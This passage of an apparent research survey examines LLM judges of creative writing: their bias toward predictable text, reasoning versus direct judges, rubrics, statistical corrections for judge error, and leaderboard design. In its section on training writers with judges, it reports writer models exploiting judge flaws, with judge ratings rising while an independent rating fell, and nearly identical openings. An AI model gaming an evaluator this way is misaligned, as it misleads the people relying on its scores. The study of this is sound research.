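probability of picking x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed. If post-training increased this preference, b would become more negative from one stage to the next.

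Before this, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows b when they asked the judges which story was better, and how often each judge preferred the intact story under two wordings.

| Judge | b, asked for "better" | Chose intact story, asked for "better" | Chose intact story, asked for "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
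| OLMo-2, base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed between the base and final models. The two stories in an average OLMo-2 pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so a b of −0.057 moves the base model's choice 2.3 percentage points towards the more predictable story, compared with 2.8 points for the final model. Zephyr's estimates moved in the opposite direction.

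The estimates are uncertain. The 95% upper bound on the preference's growth was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs with the widest differences in surprise. That rules out a large increase, but OLMo-2's small initial preference could still have doubled.

Post-training had a much larger effect when judges were asked which text was more creative. Both base models nearly always chose the intact story over its scrambled words, but none of the trained judges did so reliably. OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" whichever text came first. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr's judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual". A judge that favoured familiar text would have chosen the intact story. When asked which text was better, all the judges reliably chose the intact story, so they could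 tell it from the scrambled text.

The trained judges didn't fail in the same way on real stories, where their choices varied instead of just following position. But when the models were asked for the better story, Zephyr's preference for longer ones more than doubled from the base model to the DPO model, and OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones grew.

These results may not apply to larger judges, because the judges tested from both families are small. The study used only ten prompts, so the intervals are wide and may still be too narrow. It also cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some ended mid-sentence. The "better" prompt contained a grammatical mistake ("The more better response is"), but the two judges retested on the scrambled-text check with correct grammar also passed.

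A more serious problem is that the two stories in every pair came from different training stages. Stories from later stages were more predictable, so it is hard to separate a judge's response to predictability from its response to anything else that changed between stages. When the researchers controlled for stage, some estimates changed sign. They therefore report only that they found no sign of the expected growth in the judges' preference for predictable stories, and don't claim to know whether the judges have that preference.

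### Why both results can hold

Tutone and colleagues found a judge that strongly favoured machine-written stories, while Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training barely increased judges' preference for predictable ones. The results are compatible because Tutone and colleagues tested a finished judge, and a judge could come to favour familiar text before post-training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of ordinary writing. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, although Zephyr's didn't.

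Familiarity could also explain why a Llama judge favoured stories by other companies' models. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more familiar each story was to a family's chat model than to its base model. The two families' measurements correlated at 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's, so a story that is familiar to one chat model will often be familiar to another. But the Llama judge might equally have rewarded the machine stories' polish and detail, in which case their familiarity could be incidental.

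Unpredictable text is also often worse, as Nik Khah and Bahreini found when they tried to build a cleaner test. They wanted pairs of stories from the same version of Zephyr that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't work. Raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, and a character then asks how the river can be missing from the map.

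The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They rated eight pairs from this method and the previous one without knowing how they had made each story. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 out of 5 or lower for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a judge that made the same choices might have been right.

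They therefore never gave these pairs to the judges, and it is still unknown whether judges prefer the more predictable of two equally good stories. Testing this would require stories that are both surprising and coherent, perhaps from a stronger model or from human writers whose work readers have already rated.

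## Can reasoning, rubrics or further training make a better judge of writing?

Further training helps most. After training on readers' votes, small models match other votes on amateur fiction about 80% of the time, compared with 58% to 69% before. Reasoning before the verdict helps when the training rewards correct verdicts, but much less when the judge only learns to copy another model's reasoning. Rubrics have made almost no difference to accuracy on creative writing. However, most of the gains were measured on the same kind of text as the training data, and in one large experiment, using a more accurate judge to train a writing model usually produced a worse writer.

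### Two findings about reasoning

The generative reward model that matched 78% of LitBench's Reddit votes named the better story without reasoning first. Fein and colleagues also trained versions to reason before choosing, using explanations written by GPT-4.1 as examples. These matched the votes in 72% of pairs, or 74% at the largest size. The researchers concluded that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a judge compares stories, even though it helps with maths and code.

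*Beyond Correctness* suggests almost the opposite, that a judge of taste may need to reason. Its main evidence is that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons before giving its verdict, scored 81.8% in English. But the two other RM-R1 models also reason first, and they scored only 50% to 63% across the two languages. Both started from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so earlier training in reasoning evidently wasn't enough. RM-Mistral-7B, which only outputs a number, scored 62.6% in English, matching the better of the two.

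Reasoning ability didn't predict accuracy among the prompted judges either. On WritingPreferenceBench, Doubao-1.5-Pro, which the paper lists as a standard model, did best in English, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored below 50%. On LitBench, every prompted judge had to write an explanation before choosing, and judges that wrote longer explanations weren't more accurate. Gemma 3 12B wrote the longest, but DeepSeek-R1 matched the votes more often with explanations less than a third as long. The content of the explanations made little difference, except that verdicts were right about 15% more often when the explanation discussed the plot.

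The LitBench result is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because both figures come from trained judges. Untrained models of about the same size matched the votes in only 58% to 60% of pairs. Judges trained to copy GPT-4.1's reasoning did much better than that, though not as well as judges trained on verdicts alone. The gap may be due to GPT-4.1 itself, which matched the votes in only 70% of pairs when it was the judge, so its explanations were an unreliable guide to what the forum's users liked.

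### Copied reasoning and rewarded verdicts

A judge that learns by imitation is trained on pairs of stories, each followed by a teacher's explanation and verdict. Training makes every word of both more probable, so if the explanation is 200 words long and the verdict is one, almost all of the training goes into imitating the explanation. The judge can learn to comment on imagery as the teacher does without learning to tell which story has stronger imagery.

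Reinforcement learning leaves the explanation to the judge and marks only the verdict. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair. Each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each judgment according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

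If two of eight judgments reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgment then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the judge more likely to reason as it did in the two right judgments and less likely to reason as it did in the six wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

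*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared these methods on LitBench stories, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own successful reasoning (STaR) | 60.7% |
| Imitating the reasoning of the larger Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

STaR has the model write its own reasoning, keeps the attempts that end in the right verdict, and trains the model to imitate them. With only two possible verdicts, about half of all worthless explanations will end in the right one by luck, which may be why the method gained so little. GRPO also rewards lucky guesses, but it makes reasoning that led to wrong verdicts less likely.

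The researchers added a bonus for being right in both presentation orders, but it can't explain GRPO's success. The bonus doubled the reward for every right judgment in a group, which also doubled the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages stayed the same.

The 83.2% isn't comparable with LitBench's 78%, because the labels came from another model. Raychev and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B to predict the votes on 21,000 LitBench pairs. This model, which they call Gold, matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then used Gold to relabel about 22,000 further pairs to train the smaller judges, and measured each judge's accuracy as its agreement with Gold. If a judge's disagreements with Gold were independent of Gold's errors about the votes, a judge that matched Gold on 83.2% of pairs would match the votes on about 69% (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21).

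*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using human labels. Professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same pairs with written reasoning, and the researchers kept the roughly 1,400 pairs where it agreed with the screenwriter whichever passage came first. Judges trained to imitate this reasoning were right on 58.2% to 63.1% of test pairs, depending on their size. Adding GRPO raised this to between 64.5% and 68.3%. Some of the gain may come from extra data, because the GRPO stage also used the remaining pairs and new pairs whose labels several models agreed on.

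This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between the two benchmarks. Fein and colleagues tested copied reasoning, so reasoning trained on verdicts might have done better. But training a judge by reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new material, as the two weaker RM-R1 models show.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse writer

Developers often want a judge for training another model, so Raychev and colleagues also tested that use. A second Qwen3 model, the writer, produced two stories for each prompt. The judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers used DPO to train the writer on the judge's choices. The updated writer then produced new pairs, and the cycle continued for about 460 steps. Gold compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A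 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

One study compared reasoning judges, trained with GRPO, with direct judges, which were trained with supervised fine-tuning and give only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating.

| Writer's parameters | Judge's parameters | Lead of the direct judge's writer (Elo points) | 95% interval |
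|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Only five of the eight intervals exclude zero, and they account only for uncertainty from the choice of recorded comparisons. Each figure comes from one training run per judge, so repeating the training could change the results by more than the intervals suggest.

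The reversal could have happened because the judges were given a different kind of text. They had learned from stories that people posted on Reddit, but in this experiment they compared two stories by the same language model. The stories also kept changing, because the model was being trained to produce whatever the judge preferred. If a judge slightly overrates stories with a twist at the end, the model will produce more and more twists, until a flaw that hardly affected the judge's verdicts on Reddit stories affects most of its verdicts. Accuracy on a fixed set of human stories can't show how accurate the judge will be by then.

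In one run, for example, the rating that a reasoning judge gave the writer it was training rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while Gold's rating of the same writer fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared. Across the eight settings, writers trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

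Training the judge for longer didn't always produce a better writer either. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several stages of its training, and a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later one with 82.3%. Larger judges did help, at least among direct judges. The writer with 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a judge of the same size and 1,719 with a judge of 14 billion parameters.

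The pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter as much as their number. An occasional random error has little lasting effect on a writer, but a consistent preference for one kind of opening pushes the writer the same way at every step. The researchers also suggest that reasoning judges may have learned explanations that fit the right verdicts on familiar stories but fail on new ones. They didn't test either idea. The two kinds of judge also differ in training method, so the difference may not come from reasoning itself.

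The most serious caveat is that Gold may share a weakness with the direct judges. Gold, the judges and the writers are all Qwen3 models, and Gold and the direct judges both give verdicts without reasoning. If a writer learns to exploit a shared weakness, its rating will rise even if people like its stories no better.

Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which compared the writers' best stories on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It preferred the direct judge's writer in 42 of 80 comparisons, a result they call inconclusive. The result does suggest that Gold's ratings exaggerate that writer's advantage. Its leads of 135 and 269 points in those ratings imply about 27 and 33 wins out of 40 (68% and 82%), but it won 17 and 25. The new judge is also a Qwen3 model, and no people rated the stories.

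With a direct judge and a writer of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the writer's stories at its peak began with the same line. Readers would probably have noticed this, but Gold did not detect it because a judge that compares two stories at a time has no access to the hundreds of others that start the same way.

Li and colleagues trained one writing model with their reasoning judge and another with a standard reward model, and people preferred the first model's writing in 62.7% of comparisons. But the reasoning judge was also much more accurate, agreeing with screenwriters on 68% of pairs, compared with 54% for the standard reward model. A gap that large may well matter more than the effects that Raychev and colleagues found among judges that were all fairly accurate.

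### Reference answers help, but rubrics rarely do

A developer can also give a judge more information instead of more training. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, one of them both with and without built-in reasoning. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains six sets of long texts labeled by people. In one set, the judge decides whether the final answer of a long piece of reasoning is correct. Another has 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The table shows accuracy on these two sets.

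| Judge | Checking answers, no help | Checking answers, rubric | Checking answers, reference answer | Writing, no help | Writing, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 49.7% | 47.5% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 45.9% | 48.4% | 73.4% | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2% | 54.4% | 82.9% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 40.5% | 79.8% | 51.1% | 50.8% |
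| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 69.0% | 82.3% | 52.7% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 55.7% | 89.2% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7% | 59.8% | 82.3% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.9% | 62.0% | 84.8% | 55.9% | 55.7% |

Giving judges a reference answer raised their average accuracy at checking answers from 55% to 82%, and every judge improved. Rubrics made no difference to average accuracy on that task, and all eight judges did slightly worse with both a rubric and a reference answer than with the reference answer alone. On writing, rubrics raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 57.8%. Only GPT-5.2 improved, and its 4.6-point gain may well be chance because the test had only 263 pairs.

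The reference answer helps so much because the label in this set records whether the response matches it, so a judge that has the answer only needs to compare the two. Without it, the judge has to solve the problem or find the mistake, and strong models had disagreed on these problems. Three of the eight judges scored below 50% without the answer, which is worse than always giving the more common verdict. Even with the answer, the judges were wrong 11% to 27% of the time, much as Chernyshev and colleagues found with university maths.

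Chen and colleagues didn't test reference texts on the writing pairs because no suitable ones exist. There are countless good stories to write about a lighthouse keeper, and a judge that used one of them as a standard would be measuring resemblance. It might mark down a better story for having a different plot. A rubric avoids that problem, but it only names the qualities to look for, such as originality, and the judge still has to recognise them.

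Rubrics can help when LLM judges and experts would otherwise look for different things. On one set of research reports that experts had scored for qualities such as coverage and readability, a rubric raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71%. But when judges assessed the content of scientific surveys, rubrics lowered their average accuracy from 58% to 49%.

Position bias accounts for part of the low writing scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position in both orders in 62% of pairs. Each of these pairs counts as half right, which pulls the score towards 50%. To reach 58.4% overall, it must have been right on about 72% of the other pairs. Kimi-K2.6 chose the same position in both orders in only 11% of pairs but was right on just 57% of the rest, so consistency alone doesn't make a judge accurate.

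Judges do far better on writing when quality means meeting a list of requirements. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, used writing requests with five requirements each, covering content, style, format and length. DeepSeek-R1 answered each full request, then versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. Answers written with more of the requirements should meet more of them, so they can be ranked without relying on taste.

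When the small model Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to rank these answers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the expected order, so it ordered about 93% of pairs correctly. On LitBench, a model of the same name and size matched the votes in only 60% of pairs. A reward model that Ren and colleagues trained for the ranking task reached a correlation of 0.95, close to the 0.96 that people reached. These rankings measure how well a text follows the five instructions, and a dull text can follow them all.

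### Judges trained for writing

A judge trained on writing from one source may have learned only the preferences reflected in that source. Fein and colleagues' best reward model was, on average, little better than guessing on other collections, so newer judges' results depend heavily on where their test texts came from.

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher score on LitBench, 80.7%. Its judge writes criteria for the particular request and then picks the better text. The criteria might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The underlying model, Qwen3-8B, scored 68.8% before training. Training raised a version with 0.6 billion parameters from 47.7% to 72.8%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper describes these figures as agreement with commercial models, but its scores for other judges are identical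 to those in LitBench, so the labels are presumably the Reddit votes.

This judge trained on LitBench's 43,000 training pairs and 6,000 examples of Chinese greetings, and it was tested only on data from those same two sources. Comparing it with untrained models also doesn't isolate the value of writing criteria, because only the judge had learned from the votes.

Fein and colleagues' best reward models, Gold, and Wei and colleagues' judge are quite different, but all reached between 78% and 81% accuracy on these stories. Gold's test used different pairs from the same collection, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the narrow range may mean that these judges are approaching the limit of how accurately anyone could predict the votes.

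Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains*, tested their judge, CrEval, on other sources. They trained it on mostly Chinese material, including jokes, lyrics, poems and prose, and used simple rules to label it. One rule counted a stronger model's response as more creative than a weaker model's. Another counted a response as more creative if the prompt had asked for creativity than if the prompt was ordinary. Human annotators agreed with these two rules in 87% and 81% of cases. The original texts, many of them written by people, counted as the most creative.

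Thirty people labelled test pairs from the same sources. The larger version of CrEval agreed with their labels 76.2% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.0%. The table gives the smaller version's results on other tests. A pair seems to count only if the judge is right with the two texts in either order, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Outside test | Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, before training | CrEval-7B | o3 |
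|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories against machine stories | 36 | 11.1% | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| Stories from WritingPrompts, labelled by likes | 213 | 39.0% | 45.5% | 56.3% |
| Unusual uses for a bowl, rated by people | 541 | 61.4% | 78.4% | 83.6% |

CrEval improved on its base model in all three tests, but its large gain on pairs of human and machine stories is weaker evidence than it seems. Cao and colleagues built the 36 pairs from Chakrabarty and colleagues' material and always counted the human story as more creative. CrEval had also been trained to rank human originals above machine-written alternatives, so it could have done well just by recognising human writing.

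That shortcut doesn't work on the WritingPrompts pairs if people wrote both stories, as is usual on that forum. The gain on those pairs was small, and much of it came from greater consistency. The F1 score, which doesn't require the same verdict in both orders, rose only from 56.6% to 58.2%. The bowl test is better evidence that the training carries over, but it involves short ideas, so it is weak evidence about whole stories.

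Screenwriters labelled both the 500 pairs used to test Li and colleagues' storytelling judge and much of its training data, so the judge had no outside test. Its largest version agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of the pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard reward model built from the same base model agreed on only 54.1%, whereas on LitBench a standard reward model did as well as the best generative one. The benefit of reasoning evidently varies with the stories and the labels, so the judge's 14-point advantage over the standard reward model may not hold for other kinds of fiction.

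## What do these errors do to benchmarks?

A judge that errs equally often on two systems makes them look more alike than they are. If its errors favour the worse system, that system can score higher. Knowing the judge's error rates makes it possible to correct for both effects, but measuring those rates requires people to judge the same systems on the same task, so using an LLM judge for creative writing saves little human work.

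### Even errors hide real differences

Suppose readers prefer system A's text to system B's in 60% of pairs. A judge that is right 95% of the time, whichever text is better, picks A in 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59% of pairs. A judge that is right 54% of the time, the average for prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench, picks A in 0.60 × 0.54 + 0.40 × 0.46 = 50.8%. For a judge with accuracy a,

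reported win rate − 50% = (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. With n independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 98/√n percentage points. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to shrink that margin to the size of A's reported lead. The 73% is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on LitBench.

| Judge's accuracy | A's reported win rate | Comparisons needed |
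|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | 96 |
| 95% | 59.0% | 119 |
| 73% | 54.6% | 454 |
| 54% | 50.8% | about 15,000 |

The judge at 54% needs roughly 127 times as many comparisons as the judge at 95%, because A's lead is smaller by a factor of 11.25 and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor.

Asking a judge about the same pair again gives less information than asking about a new pair. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains a small model to write stories, uses a benchmark called FictionBench. GPT-5.2 judges 40 pairs of stories seven times each, and all 280 verdicts count toward the ratings. If the judge usually repeats its verdict on a pair, the margin of error is closer to the 15 points for 40 comparisons than to the 6 points for 280. The 40 pairs also come from only 20 prompts.

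### Uneven errors can reverse a ranking

A judge's errors often favour one side. For instance, the Llama judge that gave nearly perfect marks to machine-written stories would rarely underrate a good one but would often overrate a poor one.

Suppose now that A's text is better in only 40% of pairs. The judge picks A in 90% of those, but also in 50% of the pairs where B's text is better. It picks A in 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 66% of all pairs, so the worse system appears to win easily. This judge is right in 66% of pairs overall. A judge that was right 66% of the time whichever text was better would pick A in 46.8% of pairs, which understates B's lead but still puts B first.

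Let p be the true share of pairs in which A is better. Let t be the rate at which the judge picks A when A is better, and f the rate at which it picks A when A isn't better. Then

observed = p × t + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed − f) / (t − f)

Here that is (0.66 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.40, the true figure.

The correction works only if t and f describe the judge's behaviour on this material. If they were measured on another task, such as maths answers, and came out as 0.95 and 0.05, the formula would give (0.66 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or about 68%. That is slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected 66%, and you couldn't detect the mistake from the calculation.

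A validation study therefore has to use the kind of text that the benchmark contains, preferably written by the systems it compares. It also has to report t and f separately, since overall accuracy hides any bias towards one system. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of pair. It equals (1 + t − f)/2, which in the example is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. The closer t and f are, the less information the judge's verdicts provide, and when they are equal, the correction divides by zero.

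A small validation sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, even if it comes from the right task. Suppose people label 100 random pairs and prefer A in 40 and B in 60. Those labels are enough to estimate t to within about 9 points and f to within about 13. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected win rate would be uncertain by about 21 points either way. Without a judge, the same 100 labels would be enough to estimate A's win rate to within about 10 points. This correction can therefore waste human labels, because it uses them only to measure the judge and not to compare A and B directly.

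### Setting bounds on the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels for both purposes. Its method, first presented at workshops in April 2026, combines a small set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The paper presents it as a way to estimate how often a model fails, but it works for any yes-or-no label, including whether A's text is better.

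In the small set, each pair has one of four outcomes. In the large set, only the judge's verdict is known.

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| People and judge both pick A | p × t |
| People pick A, judge picks B | p × (1 − t) |
| People pick B, judge picks A | (1 − p) × f |
| People and judge both pick B | (1 − p) × (1 − f) |
| Judge picks A, no human label | p × t + (1 − p) × f |

The method estimates p, t and f by finding the values that make the full set of observed verdicts most probable. With few human labels, the estimates of t and f can be implausible, so Shen and colleagues keep each within bounds.

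The human labels determine the bounds on t. If people prefer A in ten pairs and the judge agrees in eight, the method restricts t to between about 60% and 88%. If the judge agrees in 80 of 100 such pairs, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%. These are 75% credible intervals, so t has a 75% chance of lying inside them if the labels are all we know about the judge.

The bounds matter because small changes in t and f can greatly change the estimated win rate. In the example where the judge picks A in 66% of pairs, suppose we knew only that t was between 0.85 and 0.95 and f between 0.40 and 0.60. The true win rate could then be anywhere from 17% to 58%.

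Intervals this narrow will sometimes miss the true rates. Two independent 75% intervals would both contain them only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates vary less from sample to sample. In their tests, the mean squared error fell by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that sets separate bounds depending on how confident the judge is reduced it by up to 30% compared with the best alternative. Since these are squared errors, typical errors fell by up to about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

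The method assumes that both sets are random samples of the same model's outputs, so it doesn't help someone who has validated a judge on maths and wants to use it on poems.

### How much human labelling can a judge save?

The gains are modest partly because there is a limit on what any such method can achieve, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They started with a simpler method called prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over the large set and adjusts it by the average difference between people and the judge on the small one. If the judge picks A in 66% of 10,000 pairs, and in 100 pairs that people also labelled the judge picks A 65 times and people pick it 41 times, the judge's rate is 24 points too high on the small set, so the estimate is 66 − 24 = 42%.

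A refined version relies less on the judge when its verdicts are less informative. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better than this version, provided that:

- the scores are yes-or-no
- people label a random sample
- the method uses only the verdicts and ignores the texts themselves

Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between people's verdicts and the judge's.

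Their main result is that if a judge is no better than the model it grades, 100 human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most 200 human labels. This applies when the judge's verdicts match the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model itself succeeds. ρ² is then at most 0.5, which gives the 200-label limit.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The model and the judge each make 100 mistakes. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it rejects 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Combining 100 human labels with the judge's grades then estimates the model's accuracy about as precisely as 164 human labels alone.

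The condition rarely holds when comparing two similar writers, because each wins about half the time and most judges are right more than half the time. But the formula still applies. If the systems are evenly matched and errors are evenly spread, ρ equals 2a − 1, which gives the following limits.

| Judge's agreement with readers | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 54% | 101 |
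| 73% | 127 |
| 78% | 146 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 95% | 526 |

A benchmark without an LLM judge needs about 384 human labels to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points. Adding a judge that agrees with readers 73% of the time reduces that to about 303, and one that agrees 95% of the time reduces it to about 73. A judge can therefore save a lot of human labeling on many problems with a right answer, but little on fiction.

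When Dorner and colleagues applied the formula to real benchmarks, the limit was usually below two. With GPT-4 judging the six models on MT-Bench, the limit never reached two. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it passed two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the limit, but it stayed below two for models as strong as the judge.

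If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from two to four. A judge can be that accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Choosing which outputs people label, instead of sampling at random, can also help a little.

### Does high agreement protect a ranking?

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge whose verdicts match the truth with probability r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. With 90% agreement, it could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further information, its ranking is guaranteed to be correct only for models more than 20 points apart.

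In the worst case, a judge's errors completely reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge writes the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets those 80 and five others right, so its true score is 85. Model B gets the same 80 and 15 others right, so its true score is 95. By the judge's key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, and B scores 85 because it shares only five.

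Real rankings are often more accurate than this. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known answers. This is compatible with the other paper, which shares an author and describes what can happen rather than results on particular tasks. But correctness can help a judge choose on tasks like these, so the result doesn't show that a judge would rank novelists as accurately.

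### How creative-writing leaderboards use judges

*Rubric Curriculum RL* describes the third version of EQ-Bench Creative Writing, one of the best-known leaderboards for fiction. Each model writes three texts for each of 32 prompts. A judge first scores each text alone with a rubric, then compares texts by different models on criteria such as character, coherence and originality. For each criterion, it must name a winner and show the margin with one to five plus signs. The leaderboard converts these results into a rating similar to Elo.

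The benchmark has safeguards against three known biases. It judges each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. It cuts both texts to 4,000 characters, roughly 700 words, to reduce length bias, though the judge then never sees how a longer story ends. Some criteria penalise flowery language and excessive metaphor, which a judge might otherwise mistake for literary skill.

Surge AI, which supplies human ratings, reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", wording that suggests 43% was the lowest of several figures. Surge AI has an interest in this result because it runs a rival leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, based on over 5,000 blind comparisons by professional writers.

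One of its examples shows that EQ-Bench's safeguard against overwriting can detect the problem but have too little weight to affect the result. A user asked for a story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The human judges unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story to a rival packed with metaphors, including four in its first five sentences. EQ-Bench's judge correctly marked the rival down for verbosity and poetic overload but preferred it on the other seven criteria. By plus signs, the overwritten story won by 28 to 3.

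Giving such criteria more weight can cause the opposite problem. EQ-Bench's separate test for longer pieces counts "forced poetry" five times. *POLARIS* (2026), another project that trains a small model to write stories, applied that test's rubric to a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had become much worse after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 2.7 out of 20 on coherence, and the original scored 7.7. But the fine-tuned model's plain writing contained almost no forced poetry, so it beat the original by 41.9 to 32.2 under the official formula. When the same judge verdicts were weighted equally, it lost by 26.0 to 42.6.

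EQ-Bench seems to have changed judges over time. Surge AI describes it as using a judge based on Claude 3.7. But selfhypnosis-ai's *Qwen3.5-4B-Creative-Writing-Judge*, a small open judge released in June 2026, was tested on EQ-Bench data labelled mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that EQ-Bench has switched to a newer Claude model. Scores from different periods may therefore not be comparable.

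The leaderboard's developers have also compared possible judges. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes Judgemark, a test in which each candidate scores writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The results include how much a candidate favours its own writing or that of related models, and how well its scores correlate with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Those ratings reflect general chat, so a high correlation isn't evidence of literary taste.

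WritingBench covers many kinds of writing, from novels to book reviews, and its judge scores each text alone. *POLARIS* ran the benchmark's English literature and arts section with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The four leading commercial models all scored between 9.1 and 9.5 out of 10, so the scores barely distinguished them. As a safeguard, *POLARIS* used a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to train its own model, although both judges come from the same company.

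### An 8-billion-parameter model near the top

The creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 compares each model's writing with that of a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The default judge is GPT-4.1, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A fixed opponent gives every model the same test, but the score depends heavily on how that one judge responds to each model's style.

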